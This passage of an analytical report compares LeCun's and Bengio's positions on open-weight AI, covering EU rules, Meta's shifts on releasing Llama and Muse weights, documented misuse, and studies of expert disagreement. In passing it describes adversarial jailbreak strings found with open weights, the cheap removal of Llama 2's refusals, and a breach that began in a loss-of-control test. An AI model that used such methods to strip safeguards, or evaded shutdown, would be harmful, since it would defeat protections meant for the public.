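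Open weights make a regulator's inspections easier, an advantage LeCun could fairly claim. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Commission's Joint Research Centre is testing Chinese open models on its own secure computers and has not asked the developers for special access. With a closed model, the Commission depends on the company for access.

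Correcting a problem is much harder, because an order to Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3 would not affect the copies people already have. A fine might also be hard to collect from a company with little business in Europe.

This could put Mistral at a disadvantage. Stanciuc mentions a large German technology company that dropped Mistral for Chinese open models. The switch may have had nothing to do with regulation. But if the Commission can enforce its rules in France but not in China, careful European developers will bear costs that their rivals avoid.

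### Whose premises did the EU adopt?

| Provision | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic duties on all general-purpose models | Bengio | They bind developers whatever the use, though they mostly require paperwork |
| Lighter duties for ordinary open models | LeCun | They treat openness as a benefit worth protecting |
| No exemption for open models with systemic risk | Bengio | An open licence does not make a dangerous model safer |
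| Presumption of systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations | Bengio | The developer has to show that the model is harmless |
| No licence needed for training or release | LeCun | Developers may go ahead unless the Commission intervenes |
| Loss of control as a named risk (Code) | Bengio | It treats unintended goals as a danger to test for |
| Developers set their own limits on risk (Code) | LeCun | It relies on the judgement of the engineers |
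| Weaker models need less protection from theft (Code) | LeCun | It considers only the risk that a theft would add |
| Exclusion for research before sale | LeCun | It leaves at least part of development unregulated |
| Power to restrict or recall a model | Bengio | It lets a regulator act before a disaster |

The Act thus reflects Bengio's account of the dangers more fully than his remedies. It does not require insurance or give victims a new right to damages. In 2025, the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability. A revised EU law on defective products, which covers software, applies from December 9, 2026, but it exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity.

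The timing of the EU's rules has gone against LeCun more than their content has. In 2026 the EU passed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, to 2027 and 2028 but left the main rules on general-purpose models in place. The Commission can therefore already enforce rules on models, the kind LeCun opposes, but many of the rules on uses, which he prefers, have yet to take effect.

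## What does Meta's retreat from open weights show?

Meta published the best-known open models of 2023 and 2024, then released no new weights in its main series for sixteen months, although no law required it to stop. This history is evidence about whether open release has caused serious harm and whether anyone can rely on a company to keep publishing. It isn't a test of LeCun's design, because the Llama models were language models without the guardrails he proposes.

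### From LLaMA to Llama 4

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, in four sizes of up to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a noncommercial licence. Within about a week, somebody had posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. In March, a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600.

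Even after the leak, Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, with up to 70 billion parameters, and allowed most companies to use it commercially. LeCun helped bring about the release, although he did not build the models. In 2025 he said that he had played only a very indirect part in the first LLaMA, and that he had argued for releasing Llama 2. He had told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that "the platform that will win will be the open one".

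The licence still restricted how Llama 2 could be used. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, which kept out Meta's largest rivals. Nobody could use Llama 2's output to improve a competing language model, a rule that Meta relaxed in 2024. A separate policy banned military uses and some others. Llama 4's licence later excluded people and companies based in the EU.

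In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving them away did not reduce its revenue. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* also quotes him arguing that competition was so strong that publishing any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage". It quotes his argument that institutions with more computing power could keep in check bad actors who had less, which is also LeCun's argument about defenders. According to TIME, critics replied that open models had already led to harms such as deepfakes and might lead to worse ones.

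Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and went badly. Meta published two models, Scout and Maverick, but never released the largest, Behemoth. It had also entered a specially tuned version of Maverick in a popular public ranking. That version came second, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. LeCun told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved.

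### The rules Meta set for itself

In February 2025, before Llama 4 came out, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), which allowed for withholding a model. The framework set three levels of risk for hacking and for chemical and biological weapons. Meta still intended to release models openly, except those that would help an attacker too much. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which changed what happens at each level.

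| Risk level | Rule in February 2025 | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate | Release | Deploy |

The change is smaller than it looks, because under the first version staff also had to try to bring a dangerous model down to moderate risk. The new version is stricter about what counts as dangerous. In 2025 a model reached the critical level only if it "uniquely" enabled a catastrophic attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without it. If two companies each had a model that could help someone shut down a power grid, neither model would be unique, because the attacker could use the other. The 2026 test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to an attack. Meta also now compares the danger with what people could do without any general-purpose AI, so a rival's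 release no longer makes Meta's model look safer.

Meta's "mitigations" are the weak point for open weights. Its example of acceptable biological risk is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of the requests in a test of dangerous biology, and at least 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around its refusals. Up to 60% of requests using those tricks could therefore succeed. These figures matter even less with open weights, since researchers showed in 2023 that they could remove Llama 2's refusals for under $200. Meta does say it considers how a model will be released, so it could demand more of an open model.

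The new framework, which came a few months after LeCun left Meta, also adds loss of control as a catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, may explain the addition better than his departure does, because the law requires large developers to plan for such risks. Meta thinks the other catastrophes are more likely to be caused by attackers, who could use open or closed models, but that loss of control could happen with any model, even one that only its own staff use. The breach of Hugging Face three months later began in an internal test of this kind of model.

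### Which Muse weights has Meta released?

On July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would bring new safety risks and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as Fortune (2025) reported. Meta had set up a new laboratory a month earlier, and in April 2026 it launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights. Many developers had built their products on Llama, and *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for them.

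Meta began publishing weights again on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a language model with 30 billion parameters. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), Meta's engineers reduced the memory the model needs from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so it can run on a personal computer with one ordinary graphics card.

The larger release came on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model that has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, and its licence lets many, but not all, developers use it for free. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of Muse Spark, which was Meta's most advanced model on the market in August.

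By then Meta had newer models. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would publish the weights. Three days before the October release, Meta introduced the stronger Muse Wonder models, whose weights it has apparently not published either. So Meta has resumed publishing weights, but not those of its best models.

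Meta offered version 1.2 as a closed model for at least two months before it published the weights, which gave it some time to see how people used the model. It also gave the open version extra safety training and said the model met its thresholds for release. It published detailed test results with the weights but said the full evaluation report would follow "soon", so people could download the model before outsiders could read it.

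### Why did Meta retreat?

Zuckerberg's stated reason in July 2025 was safety, but on the same day he told investors that some models were becoming too large for most people to run, and that publishing those might mainly help competitors. Journalists have reported or suggested several other reasons, some of which fit the dates better than others.

**Safety.** The 2025 framework shows that Meta was considering the risk of dangerous models before it retreated. But Meta has never said publicly that a Llama model was too dangerous to release, and in October 2026 it published a far more capable model than any Llama. Unless its safeguards had improved greatly in between, danger alone can't explain why Meta kept its models closed and then opened a stronger one.

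*Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* (Bellan, 2025) points out that closed models are easier to make money from. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) reports that Meta's new laboratory prioritized models that the company could keep proprietary and charge for. This is strong evidence that revenue was a motive for the retreat, because Zuckerberg's 2024 reason for releasing open weights was that Meta did not sell access to its models, and that reason no longer applies.

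Meta's capital spending, mostly on data centres and equipment, reached about $72 billion in 2025, which gave it a reason to want income from its models. But it was also spending heavily when it published Llama 3.1's weights, so cost probably mattered mainly because it made revenue more important.

**The reception of Llama 4.** The *New York Times* reported in mid-July 2025 that leaders of the new laboratory had discussed abandoning Behemoth, which had done poorly in internal tests, and building a closed model instead. The timing fits well, since the report came two weeks before Zuckerberg's statement. A disappointing model explains why Meta changed its staff and plans, but it doesn't by itself explain why the next model had to be closed.

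**Use by rivals.** In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models it had made by fine-tuning Llama. Meta may have resented this, but Zuckerberg has since defended learning from other companies' models, writing in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

Revenue and competition therefore explain more of Meta's retreat than safety does. Suppose publishing a model would bring Meta $300 million a year in goodwill and outside improvements, but would end its sales of access to it. If the model is among the world's best, those sales might be worth $2 billion a year, and Meta would keep it closed. If customers prefer rival models and the sales are worth only $100 million, Meta would do better to publish.

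The figures are invented, but the pattern matches what Meta did. Meta published its models when it was not selling access, closed them when it hoped to lead, and began opening them again when it was still behind. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta returned to open models to regain momentum, reassure investors and stand out from closed rivals. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) also presents the return as a new start for a struggling strategy.

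Zuckerberg's own explanation is closer to LeCun's. He wrote in the essay that a few companies or governments should not control superintelligence, and that people with competing interests keep one another in check. He may well believe this, and it may also be good for business. He made a similar case in 2024, before the retreat, so his beliefs alone were evidently not enough to prevent it.

### Did the Llama models cause serious harm?

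Meta reported more than a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. That figure includes repeated and automatic downloads, so the number of users is much smaller. Some of the benefits of open weights are easier to see in particular projects. For example, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL adapted Llama 2 into Meditron, a family of medical models.

Safety research benefited too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used Vicuna, a chatbot made from LLaMA, to search for strings of characters that would make a model answer harmful requests. They needed the weights to calculate which characters to change. Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, so OpenAI learned of a flaw in its closed model. But an attacker with the same weights could have run the same search and kept the results secret.

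There is also clear evidence of misuse:

- The security company Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network, was writing fake news with uncensored models based on Llama 3 that it ran itself. The network had created at least 200 new websites since March.
- Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at a military academy, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to gather and process intelligence. They had trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue.
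- OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts from China that were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests. The tool itself appeared to run on a Llama model.

CopyCop is the best example of what changes when a model is open. The network first used OpenAI's hosted models, and OpenAI could close its accounts. It later ran Llama 3 on its own computers, where no company could cut off its access. But the reports don't show how many people its websites persuaded, and the network could have used another open model instead of Llama 3.

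The Chinese case shows that a licence can do little to prevent misuse of open weights. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and Meta said the researchers had broken them, but it could not take the model back. Meta also called the model outdated and its role irrelevant next to China's own investment in AI. That is a fair argument that the release added little risk, since Chinese companies were by then publishing strong models themselves.

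Nobody appears to have publicly linked a Llama model to mass deaths or to a major attack on infrastructure. Smaller crimes may have gone unattributed, but people would have noticed a catastrophe. Meta also asked 62 volunteers to attempt simulated hacking tasks with and without Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the model did not significantly improve their performance. A smaller Meta test on planning chemical and biological attacks had a similar result.

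LeCun was therefore largely right about the Llama models. Critics who expected them to cause a disaster have been wrong so far, and the benefits were substantial. But the record supports his premise that those models were weak more than it supports a general claim that open release is safe. A billion downloads of a model that can't break into a hardened network are very little evidence about the safety of releasing one that can, and GLM-5.3 is much better evidence on that question than Llama.

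In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg proposes to learn from experience in biology too, with Meta adjusting its strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". This is reasonable for a hosted model, but with open weights Meta could adjust only its next release.

### Can anyone rely on a company to keep publishing?

Developers who had downloaded Llama 4 kept it when Meta changed its plans, but their copies did not improve. Muse Glimmer came sixteen months after Llama 4. At METR's October estimate of the doubling time, the length of tasks that the best AI could complete grew about 14-fold in those months.

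LeCun's case for open release depends on open models keeping up with the frontier, but Meta's history suggests that companies have little reason to release such models. In the example above, the developer of the best model loses the most by publishing it. Companies that are behind have more reason to publish, so good open models are likely, but open frontier models are much less likely.

Open-weight models remained available after Meta's retreat. Chinese companies went on publishing strong models during the gap, and OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. Zuckerberg complained in 2026 that foreign developers had several advantages in open source. But the retreat left American developers more dependent on Chinese models, which is awkward for anyone who supports open weights because they protect independence.

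LeCun warned in 2024 that regulation would destroy open-source AI. But the longest interruption in Meta's releases began after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and before SB 53 became law. Meta objected to the EU's code during those months, but there is little evidence that European rules caused the retreat. If governments want open models near the frontier, they may have to fund them, for example through public laboratories, because leaving companies alone was not enough to keep Meta releasing them.

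Bengio can draw a different lesson from the same history, which is a good argument for putting the most important limits in law. Meta's 2025 framework ruled out releasing high-risk models, and fourteen months later Meta changed the rule without needing anyone else's permission. The new rule may be better in some ways, but a company that can rewrite its own limits can also weaken them when it falls behind.

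Meta has since given its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and to check each release against them. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the sole decision-maker. This is an improvement, because the directors could stop a dangerous release. But Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. The directors also have no duty to make Meta publish anything, and Zuckerberg has promised only to release "some" models.

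## Is the disagreement about technology, values or interests?

Meta's policy on open weights changed as its business changed. LeCun says companies that warn about dangerous AI are also following their own interests, but he defends open weights mainly for political reasons. He expects people to get most of their knowledge from AI, and he wants many groups to control it.

### LeCun's case for pluralism

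In June 2026 LeCun told the United Nations' Open Source Week that AI would soon mediate "all of our interaction with the digital world", according to Vaughan-Nichols's *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (2026). He said that if a few companies on the American West Coast and in China controlled it, they would endanger democracy, human rights and the diversity of languages and cultures. Delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed that poorer countries needed open-source AI to become more than consumers of the technology.

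At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris that month, LeCun compared AI assistants with newspapers. According to Kitson, he said that each assistant comes from a particular culture and none can "truly speak the truth", so people need a variety of them, as they do with the press.

Suppose two assistants each answer 45% of a country's questions about an election. If the owner of one changed how it described a candidate, the change would immediately affect 45% of the answers. When a newspaper does this, its rivals can read the same page as everyone else and object. An assistant answers each person privately, so outsiders may not notice.

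Open weights help because they let other people correct a model's bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that it had fine-tuned to answer political questions the original avoided. Nobody outside DeepSeek could have done this if R1 had been closed.

But open weights don't guarantee that people will use many different assistants. Anyone can copy the core of Google's Android operating system, yet outside China most Android phones come with Google's app store and search engine. People may likewise choose whichever assistant already has access to their email and calendar.

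### How Project Tapestry would work

Most countries cannot afford to train a frontier model alone, so LeCun wants them to train one together through Project Tapestry. Because the partners would exchange only weights, each could keep its own digitised cultural material at home.

Engineers call this kind of training federated learning. In its simplest form, every partner starts with the same model and trains its copy on its own data. A coordinator then averages the copies and sends the result back for another round. If partner $k$ has $n_k$ tokens of data out of a total of $N$, and its training produces the weights $\theta_k$, the shared model is

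$$\theta_{\text{shared}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\theta_k$$

Suppose three partners have 6 trillion, 3.9 trillion and 0.1 trillion tokens. The smallest, perhaps a country with few speakers of its language, would have 1% of the weight in the average. The partners could agree to give it more, but they would then have to negotiate how much each partner's texts should count. Its best chance of getting an assistant that reflects its own culture is to fine-tune the shared model afterwards, which takes far less data and computing.

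Tapestry therefore depends on the freedom to fine-tune, which people can also use to remove a model's refusals. The partners could reduce this risk by keeping the weights among themselves, but LeCun wants the project to be as open as possible.

### Are the warnings a bid for control?

In November 2026, LeCun accused Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, of "medieval obscurantism". According to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026), LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman Empire "banning the printing press for Arabic" and said that Amodei wanted open models outlawed so that he "would stay in control".

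Historians dispute whether the Ottomans formally banned printing, but Muslims in Istanbul did not print books in Arabic script until the 1720s, almost three centuries after Gutenberg. The comparison is a fair warning about how long a restriction on knowledge can last. It fits a model like GLM-5.3 less well, because someone who reads in a book how to break into a computer network still has to do it themselves.

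Amodei had not publicly answered by November 25, but in July he had rejected much the same accusation in a statement on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He also opposed stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, since the criminals who might misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he wanted the results used to judge whether open weights were riskier.

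The statement counts against LeCun's claim that Amodei wants to outlaw open models in general. But if a government blocked every model that failed the tests, it would in effect ban open release of the most dangerous ones, and Anthropic would face less competition from them. So LeCun's suspicion is reasonable for models near the frontier.

LeCun's explanations of Amodei's motives don't fit together well. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". In November he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers to keep control. But a deluded person believes his own warnings, and a company that wanted to profit from warnings would be unlikely to choose ones that were such bad marketing. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai more plausibly argues that Anthropic's safety claims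 and commercial interests reinforce each other, partly by reassuring investors. Amodei could then sincerely believe his warnings and also benefit from them.

In July 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang organised an open letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). All three companies depend on selling access to closed models, so this commercial interest alone can't explain why Anthropic took a different position. However, signing a letter commits a company to little, and Google and OpenAI also publish some smaller open models.

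### How Bengio weighs concentrated power

Bengio also fears concentrated power. He considers a dictatorship built with AI more likely than loss of control. In September 2026 he told AFP that he wanted a world closer to "democratic values and values of power sharing", The Korea Times reported. To him, sharing power means governing AI through institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards rather than giving everyone a copy of the models.

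A simple calculation shows how people with the same two fears can reach different policies. Suppose $n$ groups have the most powerful AI, and the chance that one of them comes to dominate everyone else is 50% divided by $n$. Each group also has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, through malice or carelessness. If the groups act independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

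| Groups with the AI | Chance of domination | Chance of catastrophe if $p$ is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of catastrophe if $p$ is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | Under 0.001% |
| 20 | 2.5% | 2% | Under 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 63% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | Under 0.001% | Nearly 100% | 1% |

If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, the safest row is the one with 20 groups, which resembles Bengio's coalition of governments. If $p$ is 1 in 100 million, the safest row is the one with 1,000 groups. Someone who feared both outcomes equally could therefore choose either policy, depending on how often attackers would succeed. Open weights could put the model in a million hands or more, so LeCun's position depends on $p$ being extremely small. He thinks it is, because defenders will have better AI.

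The numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on assumptions that favor both men's positions. Twenty governments might collude, which would make domination more likely than 2.5%. A million copies of a model also don't give their holders equal power, because a company with a million chips can run it on a far larger scale than a newspaper with one.

LeCun and Amodei also fear different kinds of concentration. When DeepSeek's models caused a stir in 2025, LeCun said that open source was catching up with closed source, not China with the United States, according to 凤凰网. Amodei's main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and he thinks whether the weights are open makes no difference to that danger.

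### What employers and funding explain

One way to test whether someone's interests shape their views is to see whether the views change when the interests do. LeCun worked for Meta, which benefited from open models, until the end of 2025. Since then he has defended open weights at least as strongly and become blunter. In 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, he told senators that not every model should be open. In 2026 he called the American block on Anthropic's newest models medieval. So his salary from Meta does not explain his views, and working there may have made him more diplomatic.

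But this is a weak test, because his new company may benefit from openness too. Kitson describes AMI Labs as open source, and a young company can gain outside research and recruits by publishing its work. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion, and its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia profits when people run open models. A better test will come if AMI Labs builds a model worth billions of dollars and has to decide whether to publish the weights.

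Bengio's change of view went against his interests. Before ChatGPT, he played down the arguments of colleagues who thought AI unsafe. In October 2026 he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. His new view implied that his life's work might do great harm, which few people would want to believe. He adopted it in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero, so LawZero's funding can't have caused the change.

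That funding could still make it harder for Bengio to change his mind again. LawZero has no shareholders, but Canada and Germany provided C$300 million (US$216 million) because they take the danger seriously. Including its first $30 million from donors, LawZero has about a quarter as much as AMI Labs raised in one round. It would struggle to raise the billions it still wants if he announced that ordinary AI agents were safe.

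Bengio's confession is also weaker evidence against LeCun's view than it may seem. LeCun, who has also devoted his career to deep learning, could be reasoning from the same motive. But people who have changed their minds often blame bias for their earlier opinion, and a motive for believing something doesn't make it false. Bengio also had reasons for his opinion in 2019, since AI was much weaker then.

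### What studies of expert disagreement found

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. Their answers formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

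| Statement | Share of experts who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| People can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 35% |

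Field found that 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate the risks, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Reading a short article about AI risk also changed few minds. Unfamiliarity cannot explain LeCun's scepticism, since he argued about instrumental convergence with Russell in 2019.

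The clusters don't describe LeCun and Bengio well either. LeCun expects to build agents that people can control, and Bengio wants to build AI that really is a tool. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the percentages may not be representative.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive exercise in 2023 and published the results in 2024. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists, and people in the effective altruism movement had helped to recruit them. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical concerned participant spent 31.

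At the start of the study, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI capable of operating and avoiding shutdown outside its developer's control. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. By that estimate, even evidence as striking as the breach of Hugging Face would leave most of the disagreement in place. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of severe harms,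 the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon harm would occur and how severe it would be.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) examined LeCun directly in *Why They Disagree*, the newest of these studies. They used several language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI between 2018 and 2026, and had human coders check a sample. They paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found 7,526 contradictory pairs. They then looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

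| Type of root disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes, such as whether defensive AI can contain an attack | 40% |
| Forecasts, such as how quickly AI will improve | 26% |
| Present or past facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |

Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can permanently control superintelligence. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun and Bengio disagree on the same two questions, although Bengio is more hopeful than Yampolskiy because he thinks a reliable method of control exists.

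All three studies suggest that experts disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different expectations about how AI will behave and how soon. But the studies covered opinions about risk, not opinions about policy. One participant in the 2023 exercise thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most people dying in the same way as to a 25% chance. For someone with that view, even a large difference in forecasts would not justify a difference in policy. A person choosing a policy on open weights also has to decide how much safety to give up for diversity, which is a question of values.

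### Changing one premise at a time

The table below is a thought experiment about which beliefs matter most to each man's policy position. Each row changes one premise and keeps his other views the same. The results are this report's own analysis, and neither LeCun nor Bengio has endorsed them.

| Change | Publishing the strongest models | Law on developers |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun accepts Bengio's timelines | Still in favour | Can no longer call it premature |
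| LeCun accepts Bengio's view of misuse | Against, if the model has dangerous abilities | Accepts compulsory tests before release |
| Bengio has a proven guardrail | Still against, if the model has dangerous abilities | Wants licences that require the guardrail |
| Bengio gives pluralism as much weight as LeCun does | In favour for more of the borderline cases | Wants licences that small groups can get |

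**LeCun with Bengio's timelines.** In 2023 Bengio expected human-level AI between 2028 and 2043. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert on a panel in spring 2026 expected it in 2050, if it came this century at all. That panel may be too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks four times out of five, and METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

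Faster progress would strengthen LeCun's main argument as well as Bengio's. In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. LeCun could cite the second forecast as a reason to publish weights sooner. But if powerful AI arrived before his own design was ready, it would probably be based on the language models he calls intrinsically unsafe, so he would have good reason to want rules for their developers.

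Other people's views also suggest that beliefs about timelines do not determine policy positions. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its effects to arrive more slowly, and their policy centres on resilience rather than control of models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts language models as much as LeCun does, but he supported SB 1047. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that he called the regulation of open-source AI "THE most important unresolved issue in the immediate term".

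Adopting Bengio's view of misuse would change LeCun's policy the most. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to wait for test results, raising the chance of danger from 0.1% to 5% lowered the smallest harm that justified waiting from 6,018 months of the model's benefits to 138 months. If LeCun raised his estimate by as much, harms about 44 times smaller would be enough for him to favour waiting. He could still pursue pluralism by publishing weaker models and sharing the strongest ones among Tapestry's partners.

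Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, holds roughly this combination of views. He has invested in LeCun's company, AMI Labs, according to Capacity's *AI godfather, Yann LeCun who thinks LLMs are a dead-end just raised* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work, values open weights but calls it "irresponsible" to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. Schmidt evidently sees no contradiction between backing LeCun's technology and supporting limits on release, though investing in a company doesn't mean agreeing with its founder about everything.

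Not everyone who accepts the danger would support a ban. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* mentions a poll in which experts were split on banning future open models that people could use to create such weapons. The danger was a premise of the question, so those who opposed a ban must have doubted that it would work or thought its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

If a guardrail were proven to work for full agents, Bengio would lose his main reason for treating every powerful agent as unsafe. A licence could then work like a building code, with inspectors checking that the developer had installed the guardrail correctly. Failing to use it would also be strong evidence of negligence in court. His position on open weights would hardly change unless someone also invented a safeguard that users could not remove. Amodei allows for this possibility in his July statement, which mentions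 promising research on safer open models, some of it Anthropic's own.

Bengio already gives pluralism some weight, though less than LeCun does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which he chairs, treats access to the benefits of open models as a policy goal but warns that small increases in risk can add up. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is a little closer to LeCun's view. It lists the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the main benefits of open weights, but still says developers should manage the risks.

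Suppose Bengio came to think pluralism made each month of open use five times as valuable. In the same example, with a 5% chance of danger, the smallest harm that would justify waiting would rise from 138 to 690. He would then publish some models he would now hold back, such as one that might cause a costly wave of fraud. But if he thought a model might help someone start a pandemic, and put that harm at 10,000, pluralism would have to make open use more than 70 times as valuable before he would publish without waiting.
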